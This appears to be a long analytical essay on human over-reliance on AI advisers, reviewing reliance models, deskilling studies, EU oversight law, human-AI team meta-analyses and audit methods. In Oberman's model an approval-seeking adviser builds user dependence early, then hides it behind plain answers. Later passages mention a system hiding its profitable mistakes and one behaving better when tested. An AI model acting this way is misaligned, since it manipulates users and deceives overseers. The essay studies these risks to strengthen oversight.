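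For example, a trainee doctor might ask a chatbot whether a patient can take two drugs together and get the correct answer, yes. A month later, the patient's kidneys begin to fail. The answer has now changed, because the kidneys clear one of the drugs from the body. A trainee who knew this would see the change, but one who had learned only the "yes" might not think to ask again.

Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, make a similar argument about scientists, who may come to believe that they understand more than they do. They also warn that if AI tools favour certain methods and questions, those could crowd out others across science without anyone noticing. They fear a period in which scientists "produce more but understand less". Even if every result were correct, the questions that the tools handle badly might go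 unstudied.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues base their argument on how language models work, listing seven differences from human judgement, including that models start from text instead of experience, have no goals of their own and can't monitor their own uncertainty. According to a popular version in Scientific American, a model can't know when it is making something up because it can't represent truth at all. Some of this is too strong. GPT-4o reduced its false claims by about three-quarters when told to be accurate, which is hard to explain if it can't tell true statements from false ones. A defender could answer that the model had only learned what accurate writing looks like, but if that works well enough, it is unclear why a user should care about the difference.

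Some evidence suggests that models reach good judgements in an odd way. *The illusion of judgment in LLMs* (Bownds, 2025) describes a study in which Loru and colleagues compared six language models with experts at rating the reliability of news outlets. The models often agreed with the experts, but they may have relied on associations between words instead of the standards an expert would apply. If so, they might stop agreeing with experts when rating an unfamiliar outlet. That would make their future answers less accurate, but it would do no harm where the answers are right.

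Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning but think it rests on an unfair comparison. It compares a human who has a body, colleagues, a working life and institutions that correct mistakes with a language model considered alone, without the people who use it or the organisations that decide what happens to its answers. Human judgement is often poor without such help too. People become reliable largely because of written records, repeated experiments and critics who look for errors. Astronomers rely on telescopes, which don't see as they do, because they know how to test what telescopes show. They conclude that we should judge the whole practice in which people question, check and use a model's answers.

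This reply is convincing about the comparison, and it also fits the airline passengers who safely rely on a pilot they can't check. Somebody has to know the reasons and notice if they stop applying. In a hospital, a pharmacist who reviews the trainee's prescriptions can do that, which makes the trainee's "yes" a fairly harmless shortcut.

But the reply offers less to people who use a chatbot by themselves. Someone who asks it whether to forgive his brother has no pharmacist to check the answer. The practice that Cabitza and Colombo want to judge consists only of him, so if he accepts the answer because it sounds wise, nobody else will ask what it was based on.

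## Whether reliance on an AI adviser feeds on itself

Someone who asks a chatbot whether to forgive his brother will probably ask it about something else next month. If each answer he follows makes him slightly more willing to follow the next, he could come to rely on it heavily without deciding to. Oberman, whose driver gradually stopped checking his directions, has built a mathematical model of this worry, which describes when an adviser that can only talk would gain by making people depend on it.

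### A model of growing reliance

The model follows one number, ε (epsilon), the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice. If the driver takes the recommended route one time in ten and otherwise drives as he would have anyway, ε is 0.10. After each round of advice, it changes by this rule:

ε(next) = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here δ (delta) is the fraction of existing reliance that fades in a round. η (eta) is how strongly the adviser's message builds reliance, and it acts only on the share of behaviour that doesn't yet follow the advice. η might be high for a flattering message and zero for a plain answer.

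Suppose, for illustration, that ε starts at 0.10, η is 0.10 and δ is 0.05. In the first round the driver loses 0.005 of his reliance and gains 0.09, so ε rises to 0.185. After ten rounds it is about 0.56. It levels off at η/(η + δ), about 0.67, where the gain in each round equals the loss. If the adviser switched to plain answers after the tenth round, ε would take about 34 rounds to fall back to 0.10.

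In this equation, reliance grows more slowly as it rises, so it doesn't feed on itself directly. The same message adds 0.09 when ε is 0.10 but only 0.04 when ε is 0.60. But people who rely on the adviser give it more approval, so an adviser trained on approval can learn to send more of the messages that raise reliance.

### What the person can still guarantee

Oberman defines a person's power as the value she can secure whatever the adviser says:

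W(ε) = the maximum, over her plans, of the minimum, over the adviser's messages, of the value she gets

She assumes that the adviser will send the worst possible messages and picks the plan that does best against them. The adviser's power is how far its messages can move events from what she would have done by default. In a single round, that power can't exceed ε.

In the paper's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0. Without the adviser, she always does the hard task. If the adviser keeps recommending the easy one, her average falls to 1 − ε, or 0.7 when ε is 0.3.

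More influence can never raise this guarantee if the adviser can recommend anything she could do, including what she already intended. An adviser with an ε of 0.5 can then imitate one with an ε of 0.3 by using its extra influence to tell her to do what she already intended, so it can do at least as much harm. The condition is realistic for a chatbot, which can write almost any text.

Small amounts of influence can also add up. γ (gamma) is the weight given to each round relative to the one before, so a γ of 0.9 makes next week count for 90 per cent as much as this week. The person's loss is at most ε/(1 − γ)². With a γ of 0.9, the most she could ever get is 10, and an ε of only 0.05 allows a loss of up to 5.

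Even if the adviser always recommends the hard task, and she does as well as before, the result she can count on still falls to 1 − ε. Oberman takes this measure of power from the republican idea of freedom, in which a servant with a gentle master is still unfree. By this measure, a doctor who always follows a more accurate AI has lost power, although she makes fewer mistakes. Oberman's overall index of loss credits real benefits like hers. A defender of deference could fairly add that the worst imaginable adviser is poor evidence about a system that people have tested and still monitor.

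### When building reliance pays

The adviser's objective in the model is approval rather than power. Approval depends on how useful its message is and, at a rate α (alpha), on how much the user already relies on it. Oberman assumes that people who already defer to an adviser second-guess it less and rate it higher. Each round, the adviser can either give the best answer it has or send a slightly less useful message that builds reliance but lowers its approval by c.

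The second option is an investment. The adviser loses c now and gains αη in the next round, and smaller amounts later as the reliance fades. With a new user and no end date, this pays only if

γ > c / (αη + c(1 − δ))

so an adviser that cares only about the present never does it.

Oberman's main example sets α at 1, c at 0.1, η at 0.01 and δ at 0, which puts the threshold at about 0.909. The adviser's γ is 0.95, and the user begins each session with no reliance. A reliance-building message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to approval in every later round. In a 15-round session, the discounted gains from the 14 later rounds total 0.097, slightly less than the cost. A sixteenth round raises the total to 0.102. The adviser's best strategy is therefore to build no reliance in 15-round sessions and some in 16-round sessions.

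The change at 16 rounds is smaller than it sounds, because the adviser would send only one such message. The table applies the same formulas to longer sessions.

| Length of session | Reliance-building messages | Reliance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rounds | 0 | 0% |
| 16 rounds | 1 | 1% |
| 30 rounds | 12 | 11% |
| 100 rounds | 54 | 42% |
| Unlimited | 64 | 47% |

The adviser sends all these messages at the beginning, when it has the most time to benefit from them, and afterwards gives only plain answers. Someone who inspected it in its second year would find nothing wrong. If γ were 0.99, it would keep sending them until reliance reached about 90 per cent.

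These results are sensitive to the assumptions. If 5 per cent of the user's reliance faded each round, the threshold would rise to 0.952, and the same adviser would never build reliance.

The assumption that building reliance lowers approval may be too optimistic. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations in which Claude risked taking over their judgement. If users like such replies straight away, c is zero or less, there is no threshold, and even an adviser trained on one reply at a time would learn to send them. But the ratings might instead come from people who were generous because they already relied on Claude, which is the effect α describes. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

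### Certification, caps and resets

Oberman uses the model to test three safeguards. In one, a regulator certifies an adviser once, before launch, after finding that people follow only a small share, ε, of its advice and that no message can shift their behaviour by more than ε. The adviser's messages then raise ε. Every later message still passes the test, because in the model no message can shift behaviour by more than the current value of ε. A launch check that doesn't account for how long people will use the system therefore can't rule out an almost total loss of control.

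A cap on influence does better, because if something outside the conversation keeps ε below a fixed level, the person's guarantee can fall only so far. But a cap doesn't undo past harm. Suppose that ε can never exceed 5 per cent, and that every week an adviser urges a widow to sign her house over to a swindler. The chance that she has done so within 50 weeks could reach 92 per cent. A cap is also hard to picture in practice, since it would have to stop people from following advice they want to follow. Oberman acknowledges that the people enforcing it would be using AI advisers too.

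The third safeguard is to wipe the AI's memory every so often and return reliance to its starting level. If the sessions are short enough, at most 15 rounds in the example, the adviser always loses more by building reliance than it gains from it, so it has no reason to try. But the user still remembers earlier sessions, and the driver who opens a new chat still won't look at the road signs. Oberman allows for users who begin each session trusting the adviser, but assumes this initial trust stays fixed, when in practice it might rise from one session to the next. A more dependable version might ensure that training never rewards an adviser for approval it earns in later sessions.

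### What the model leaves out

Oberman calls the equation "deliberately a caricature". In it, the driver either takes the recommended turn or drives the route he had in mind. He can't infer from a strange detour that there is traffic ahead and choose a third road, although sensible people often use advice this way. The paper's supplement shows that someone who reasons from the advice can guarantee at least as much as someone who doesn't, and that the two guarantees are equal when ε reaches 1.

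The model also leaves out changes in what people want. This matters little for travel directions but a great deal for advice about a marriage. A woman who gradually adopts the idea of a good life she finds in her chatbot's answers would judge its advice by standards she picked up from it.

In the equation, reliance never depends on whether the advice is good, so the driver would trust his assistant as much after the flood as before it. Oberman assumed this to cover the worst case, but people's reliance does change when they can see the mistakes. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, reliance started high, and a good record kept it high rather than raising it. This is nearly the reverse of Oberman's example, in which the user's reliance starts at zero. However, the participants in the experiments had only five conversations, and may already have trusted chatbots after years of using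 them.

The theorems describe what an ideal adviser would do, and are not evidence that any present chatbot does it. But training could produce much the same behaviour even in a chatbot that doesn't plan, if its developers rewarded whatever kept customers coming back.

### Whether people rely on AI more over time

*LLMs as Oracles* offers the most direct evidence that reliance is growing. It measures how often people ask a language model to make a personal judgement for them instead of helping them make it. "Should I quit my job?" counts, but a request for the considerations on each side doesn't. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, the share of such requests rose between 2023 and 2026. A change in who uses chatbots could have caused this rise, so the paper also examines the chat histories of 52 volunteers, about 140,000 prompts, and finds similar trends.

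The volunteers had underestimated how often they did this. Many were surprised and unhappy when they saw the analysis, and said they meant to do it less. This fits well with Oberman's claim that people don't feel the loss as it happens. But the histories record only what people asked, and someone may ask a chatbot whether to quit her job and then ignore the answer.

The same paper has some evidence that a chatbot's behaviour affects reliance, as η does in the model. It reanalysed a longer study of 1,015 people who talked to sycophantic AI systems and found that models biased towards a particular perspective led people to ask for more judgements of this kind.

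Trust also seems to rise with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised chatbots over several sessions, participants found the chatbot more competent and useful each time and felt closer to it, whichever version they had. They also told it more about themselves, though the study can't show that one change caused the other. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people as they wrote with a language model. Their trust in the model rose by 0.111 points per turn on a seven-point scale, while their confidence in their own ability tended to fall. But people who trusted the model more lost less confidence in themselves.

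None of this shows that people trusted the systems too much, because if a chatbot answers well, people have good reason to trust it more in the third session than in the first.

### Detecting growths with and without AI

Growing reliance would be less worrying if people could easily reverse it. But Oberman notes that neither a cap nor a reset would restore skills lost through disuse. The model does not include this loss.

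The best-known evidence on this comes from bowel examinations. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. The clinics used it only on randomly chosen days, so the researchers could measure how well 19 experienced doctors did without it. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 examinations done without AI. The fall of six percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be chance.

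The doctors may have grown used to the AI pointing things out and searched less carefully without it. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested the extra work could explain the fall. He also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

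Some of the study's own figures are also reasons for caution. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, below the 28.4 per cent they found before they had it. AI usually raises detection, so something else may have lowered the rate on all days, although this difference could be chance. The rate without AI fell from 37.5 to 22.4 per cent among the five women doctors but only from 25.2 to 22.4 per cent among the 14 men. Rates also fell most at the clinics where they had been highest, as one would expect if some of those high rates had been luck. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas and cancers as before.

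A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
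| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after losing the AI. The less experienced doctors' apparent improvement largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for differences between individual doctors. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors' decline was temporary, because Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the AI was still in use on other days. If so, Osmani was probably right that the doctors' habits had changed but they still had the skill.

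The Norwegian result is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The AI hadn't helped these doctors, so they may never have relied on it. Some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations after losing the AI.

Other clinical evidence is scarce. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. AI can also help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six doctors and reported that those who had trained with AI later got better results.

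### Skills that people never build

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises an experiment by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students given unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 48 per cent higher in mathematics practice than students without it, but 17 per cent lower in a later exam that both groups took without it. The drop was smaller for students who used a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor. The paper's own study of a commercial learning platform found the same pattern. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems and learned less from them.

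*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes randomised experiments in which 1,222 people worked on mathematics or reading comprehension. Those who used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes and then lost it did worse on their own and gave up sooner. That is too little time to forget how to do arithmetic, so they probably lost patience more than ability. The impatience might wear off by the next day, or become a habit in someone who uses AI all day.

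Reliance on an AI adviser would feed on itself if it weakened people's skills and weaker skills made them rely on AI more. This could happen without any adviser trying to cause it. There is good evidence that relying on AI weakens skills, since the students who practised with GPT-4 learned less. There is less evidence that losing a skill makes people rely on AI more. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were more persuasive than false ones only when people were already confident of their own answers. Someone who has lost a skill may therefore be worse at spotting bad advice, but she wouldn't necessarily ask for more advice. None of these studies tracked both effects in the same people, so nobody knows how quickly reliance would grow or whether it would stop growing by itself, as it does in Oberman's equation.

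People might also fail to notice that relying on an AI has left them less able to work without it. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. People asked more often when help was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Their scores with the AI also overstated how well they later did alone. An employer who judged trainees by their assisted work would overestimate them in the same way, and might find out only when the AI failed and a trainee had to take over.

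## Whether scrutiny can be kept up

People may not notice that their skills are fading, so good intentions alone probably won't keep them checking what an AI tells them. Lawmakers, designers and AI companies have proposed various safeguards. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents a framework for human oversight, drawn from computer science, psychology and law, in which effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. A driver who sees a flood warning can brake, but an official who can't judge a borrowing plan doesn't know when to use her power to refuse to sign it. Most safeguards have the same problem when an AI knows far more than its user, because the user can't tell when to intervene.

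### The power to overrule

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place in education. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. If a system identifies people remotely, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions for policing and border control.

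Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely too much on the system's output.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. They will now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

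Even then, Article 14 will cover only some of the advice people take from AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites the Commission's estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk. A general chatbot that someone asks for marriage advice probably isn't one of them.

Where Article 14 does apply, it requires more than a signature. Europe's data protection law already restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing", which lawyers usually read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that this requirement can protect people less than Article 14, under which a supervisor need not approve every case but must be able to intervene effectively. The finance minister who reduced her committee's review to a signature might satisfy the data protection rule, but she would find it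 harder to satisfy Article 14.

But it is hard to say how much oversight is "effective". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* points out that there is no agreed measure of "safe enough", and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that ordinary compliance testing can't easily check the oversight requirement. For example, an inspector who confirms that a stop button works still can't confirm that someone would press it at the right moment.

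Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the law makes the company that provides the system responsible for making overseers aware of automation bias, although many of the causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but not whether a loan officer has 20 applications to review before lunch or 200. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat displaying a notice about automation bias as enough to meet the duty. They would prefer to read the law as requiring measures that reduce the bias, with technical standards that refer to current research and hold both the provider and the organisation using the system responsible. This seems the better reading, because a loan officer with 200 applications can be aware of automation bias and still not have time to check each one properly.

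### Overseers who defer

Studies of overseers give some support to the worry that they defer too. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal side of oversight, cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI help, though the AI may still have prevented more errors than it caused. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people made decisions with the help of a risk score. They stayed close to the score, but their decisions became no more accurate, and in some conditions the racial disparity grew.

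Much of this research was done in laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most work on oversight for either using artificial checking tasks or being largely conceptual. Professional overseers might do better than laboratory participants because they know the work and may lose their jobs over a mistake, or they might do worse because they have to stay alert for years.

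One response is to stop relying on individual overseers. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a proposal for "institutional oversight" by a researcher named Green. An organisation would have to evaluate an AI system and justify using it, subject to review and approval by a democratic body. This would help with an AI that draws on more knowledge than any single official has, because a review body can commission trials and hear from critics, which an official with only one recommendation cannot do. However, Parliament, the courts and the Post Office's board all had formal power over Horizon or its use as evidence, and they took two decades to correct it.

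### Do people and AI do better together?

Michelle Vaccaro and her colleagues have twice analysed experiments that compare people using AI with people alone and AI alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first analysis. Both report results as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation so that experiments with different scoring can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

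| People using AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

So AI usually helped people, but the pair did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. In the 2024 analysis, when people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, adding a person produced a loss of 0.54 compared with the AI alone.

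In one of the experiments, an AI that spotted fake hotel reviews was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and people who saw the AI's answer before deciding 69 per cent. In another task from the same experiment, an AI with the same accuracy classified pictures of birds. People were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know the subject can also tell when to trust the machine. The people judging hotel reviews couldn't tell, so they overruled some of the AI's correct answers.

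The losses had shown some signs of fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect either way in studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. The 2026 result suggests that the losses persist, though only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone. AI agents also did nearly all the searching and data extraction, and Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

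Giving a person the final say tends to make decisions less accurate where the AI performs better than the person, even though it is meant to protect against bad advice. This is fair evidence for deference and a problem for the false prophet concern. A critic could reply that the experiments measure average accuracy with an AI that isn't trying to mislead anyone, and that four extra mistakes in every 100 hotel reviews might be worth accepting to catch a rare disaster. That reply holds only if the person would catch the disaster, and someone who can't tell which hotel reviews are fake may not.

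Dividing the work seems more promising. More than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 analysis had a person make the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, although this is a correlation and the experiments differed in other ways too. The finance ministry could let its adviser forecast revenue and leave officials to decide how much risk the country should take. That choice depends on what the country wants, so officials would still have a job however good the forecasts became. But they would need to understand the risks, and might have to learn about those from the adviser too.

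### Making people stop and think

Designers have tried to build scrutiny into the software. A "cognitive forcing function" makes users think before they can continue, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that such functions reduced overreliance more than ordinary explanations did. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most effective ones were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome.

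Ghosh and colleagues tried the idea with language models, which often present a plan before they carry out a task. They gave 214 participants writing tasks for which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify assumptions behind the plan, and another had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

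The question about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't make the work feel more demanding. Asking both questions may have been no better, or even worse. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so a company that chose between the two by asking its customers would pick the less effective one.

Asking about assumptions might help even when the AI knows much more than the user. An official who couldn't have written a ministry's borrowing plan could still ask what it assumed about interest rates. If the answer was that they would stay low, she would know to check that assumption. The question would help her less if only an economist could recognise the dangerous assumption. We also don't know whether people would still answer such questions seriously after 500 plans. Most people have learned to click through cookie notices without reading them, and an experiment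 with only a few tasks can't show whether the same would happen here.

### Explanations and stated doubts

Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations meant to help people judge an AI's advice failed to reduce overreliance and sometimes increased people's confidence in the system. People took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and didn't examine it closely.

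The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 analysis people improved more over working alone when the AI explained itself. The 2026 result doesn't show that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. If an AI is usually better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their overall results, including an explanation that only sounds good, but the same explanation will do harm when the AI is wrong.

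An AI could also indicate how uncertain it is, either in ordinary words ("I'm not sure, maybe...") or as a score, as Ibrahim and colleagues recommend. Suppose the AI that misreads 50 of 1,000 scans marks 100 of its answers as doubtful, including 40 of its mistakes. If a second look takes five minutes, doctors could re-examine the doubtful scans in a little over eight hours, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000. They could also order a further test for patients whose scans they couldn't judge themselves.

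This safeguard is unusual because it could improve as the AI learns more, provided the AI also learns the limits of its knowledge. Current language models can't reliably recognise those limits, according to Ibrahim and colleagues. The 2024 meta-analysis found that showing an AI's confidence did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together, although most of the systems it covered were older and simpler. The safeguard also depends on the AI being honest about its doubts. A system rewarded for sales during training could leave its most profitable mistakes unflagged, and users would then trust those mistakes more than if the system had never expressed doubt about anything.

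### What companies promise and what they report

Anthropic's constitution (2026) and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave, including how they should treat users' independent judgement. Outsiders can hold the companies to these documents, but the documents aren't evidence that the models comply.

The Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied are from December 2025, before Anthropic's constitution, so they can't show whether the constitution changed anything. A fair test would repeat the measurement on later models and have someone outside Anthropic rate the conversations. It would also have to distinguish a model that helps people think from one that merely adds "but it's your decision" after its verdict.

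Companies that use AI disclose even less. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgement of the 24 risks in the AI Risk Repository. Of the 100 largest, 41 acknowledged discrimination by AI, but only six acknowledged overreliance and four the loss of human agency. Five of those six were in the information sector, which includes software and telecommunications. Among the 1,000 largest companies, an estimated 1.5 per cent acknowledge overreliance.

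The study can't show what those six companies do about overreliance. Of the 100 largest companies, 71 reported some measure against AI risks, but they rarely said which risk a measure addressed. For example, a bank may write that it trains its staff in responsible AI without saying whether the training covers when to doubt a credit score. OpenAI and Anthropic aren't in the sample because their shares don't trade publicly.

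A hospital group might check its AI carefully and never mention it in an annual report, so outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones. Saeri and colleagues want companies to state which AI risks they face and which measures address each one. They point out that British listed companies cut their carbon emissions by about 8 per cent relative to European competitors after the government made them report the figures. The same effect may be harder to get with overreliance, because companies can measure their emissions but have no standard way to count how often their staff accept bad advice from AI.

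### Asking several AIs

Few checks on an AI's advice work for a user who knows less than the AI, but one is to ask a second AI. If the two disagree about a question with one right answer, the user learns that at least one of them is wrong, even without knowing anything about the subject.

Agreement between AIs is harder to interpret. Suppose three AIs answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 90 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together only once in 1,000 questions. But they may have learned the same errors from the same web pages, and their developers may have trained them on the approval of similar people. The table shows what happens if all three get some questions wrong for a shared reason. Each AI is still right 90 per cent of the time, and its other mistakes are independent.

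| Questions in 1,000 with a shared error | How often all three agree | How often their agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 85.8% | 94.2% |
| 80 | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 90.0% |

As shared errors become more common, the AIs agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last row, the second and third AIs add no information beyond the first. A user sees only that the AIs nearly always agree, and she could easily take this as a sign that they are reliable.

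There is little direct evidence here about how often different companies' models make the same mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues had a model from a different family audit their AI agents' work, but they warn that models from different families may still make similar errors. In the incident count by Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, three language models, two of them from OpenAI, all agreed on some labels that the human reviewer rejected. The reviewer may have been wrong in some cases, and "overreliance" is a vague category, but the models' agreement didn't guarantee that a label was correct.

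Users could get more from a second AI by making it less like the first. They could choose one from a different company, give it different documents, or ask it for the best case against the first one's advice. Asking for the opposing case can bring up a fact that the user can check, but it can also produce a persuasive objection to good advice, as the experiments on conspiracy theories suggest.

### Testing an adviser's habits and results

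Another approach is to examine how an AI adviser reasons before anyone relies on it. In *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, Goldhaber proposes "Epistemic Virtue Evals", which would test whether an AI has the reasoning habits people want in a trusted adviser, but he offers no results yet. He compares a good adviser to a doctor, who serves a patient's health even when the patient would rather hear something else.

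A tester could check an AI's advice without knowing the right answer. For example, she could describe the same quarrel over a deposit twice, once as the tenant and once as the landlord, with identical facts. If the AI tells each of them that they are in the right, it is flattering at least one of them. This test would work even if the AI knew far more law than the tester. She could also add a fact that ought to change the advice and see whether it does.

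But an AI adviser's good habits are not enough. It could give the tenant and the landlord the same wrong answer, and it might behave better when it can recognise a test. Good habits in mathematics or coding also may not carry over to philosophy and long-term strategy, where, a reader of Goldhaber's essay points out, AI systems can lag behind.

Organisations can also audit advice against what happened afterwards. They would have to record each recommendation when the AI makes it, along with what it predicts, and check the prediction later, since Ibrahim and colleagues note that the effects of advice may take days or weeks to appear. The test of prophets in Deuteronomy 18 works the same way, but here it would be applied to many minor predictions before anyone trusts a major one. The auditor doesn't have to understand the advice, so the method suits a very capable adviser.

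Audits are weakest against rare disasters. If one recommendation in 1,000 is ruinous, an audit of 200 recommendations has about an 82 per cent chance of finding none. The ministry's adviser would have passed an annual audit four years running, because interest payments did fall. An audit would have caught the problem earlier only if somebody had thought to also record how much debt the government would soon have to refinance.

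Auditors could also test the overseers by planting errors. A hospital might insert 20 wrong doses among a month's recommendations, with a safeguard to stop them reaching patients, and count how many the staff catch. Catching 18 would be some evidence that the oversight works, but if staff caught only three, their signatures on the other recommendations would be very weak evidence that those were properly checked. Inspectors could measure the share of errors caught when assessing oversight under Article 14. However, the test covers only mistakes that people know how to invent, and a very capable AI's remaining mistakes may look different.

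### The price of checking

Scrutiny takes time, and people use AI largely to save time. A lawyer who spends an hour verifying a memo that the AI wrote in a minute may reasonably wonder whether it would have been faster to write it herself.

Scrutiny also leads people to reject good advice. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead overseers to discount a system's output even when it is right. Providers might even encourage this, since a system that constantly warns that its output may be wrong makes it easier to show that they took automation bias seriously. This harms the organisation that uses the system and the people the organisation makes decisions about. If a loan officer overrules a sound recommendation to lend, a family may be unable to buy a house, and nobody will record that excessive scrutiny was the cause.

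Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the law may reflect a choice to accept some human error in order to keep decisions in human hands. That choice is easier to defend for a court sentence than for a tumour scan, where most patients would presumably rather have the right answer. Even for scans, someone has to keep checking a sample to find out when the AI is no longer more accurate than doctors. A hospital could have its doctors read one scan in 20 without seeing the AI's answer, send any disagreement to a specialist, and follow the AI on the rest. This would take about 5 per cent of the original reading time, and it would give the doctors regular practice and the hospital an up-to-date record of how often the AI is wrong.
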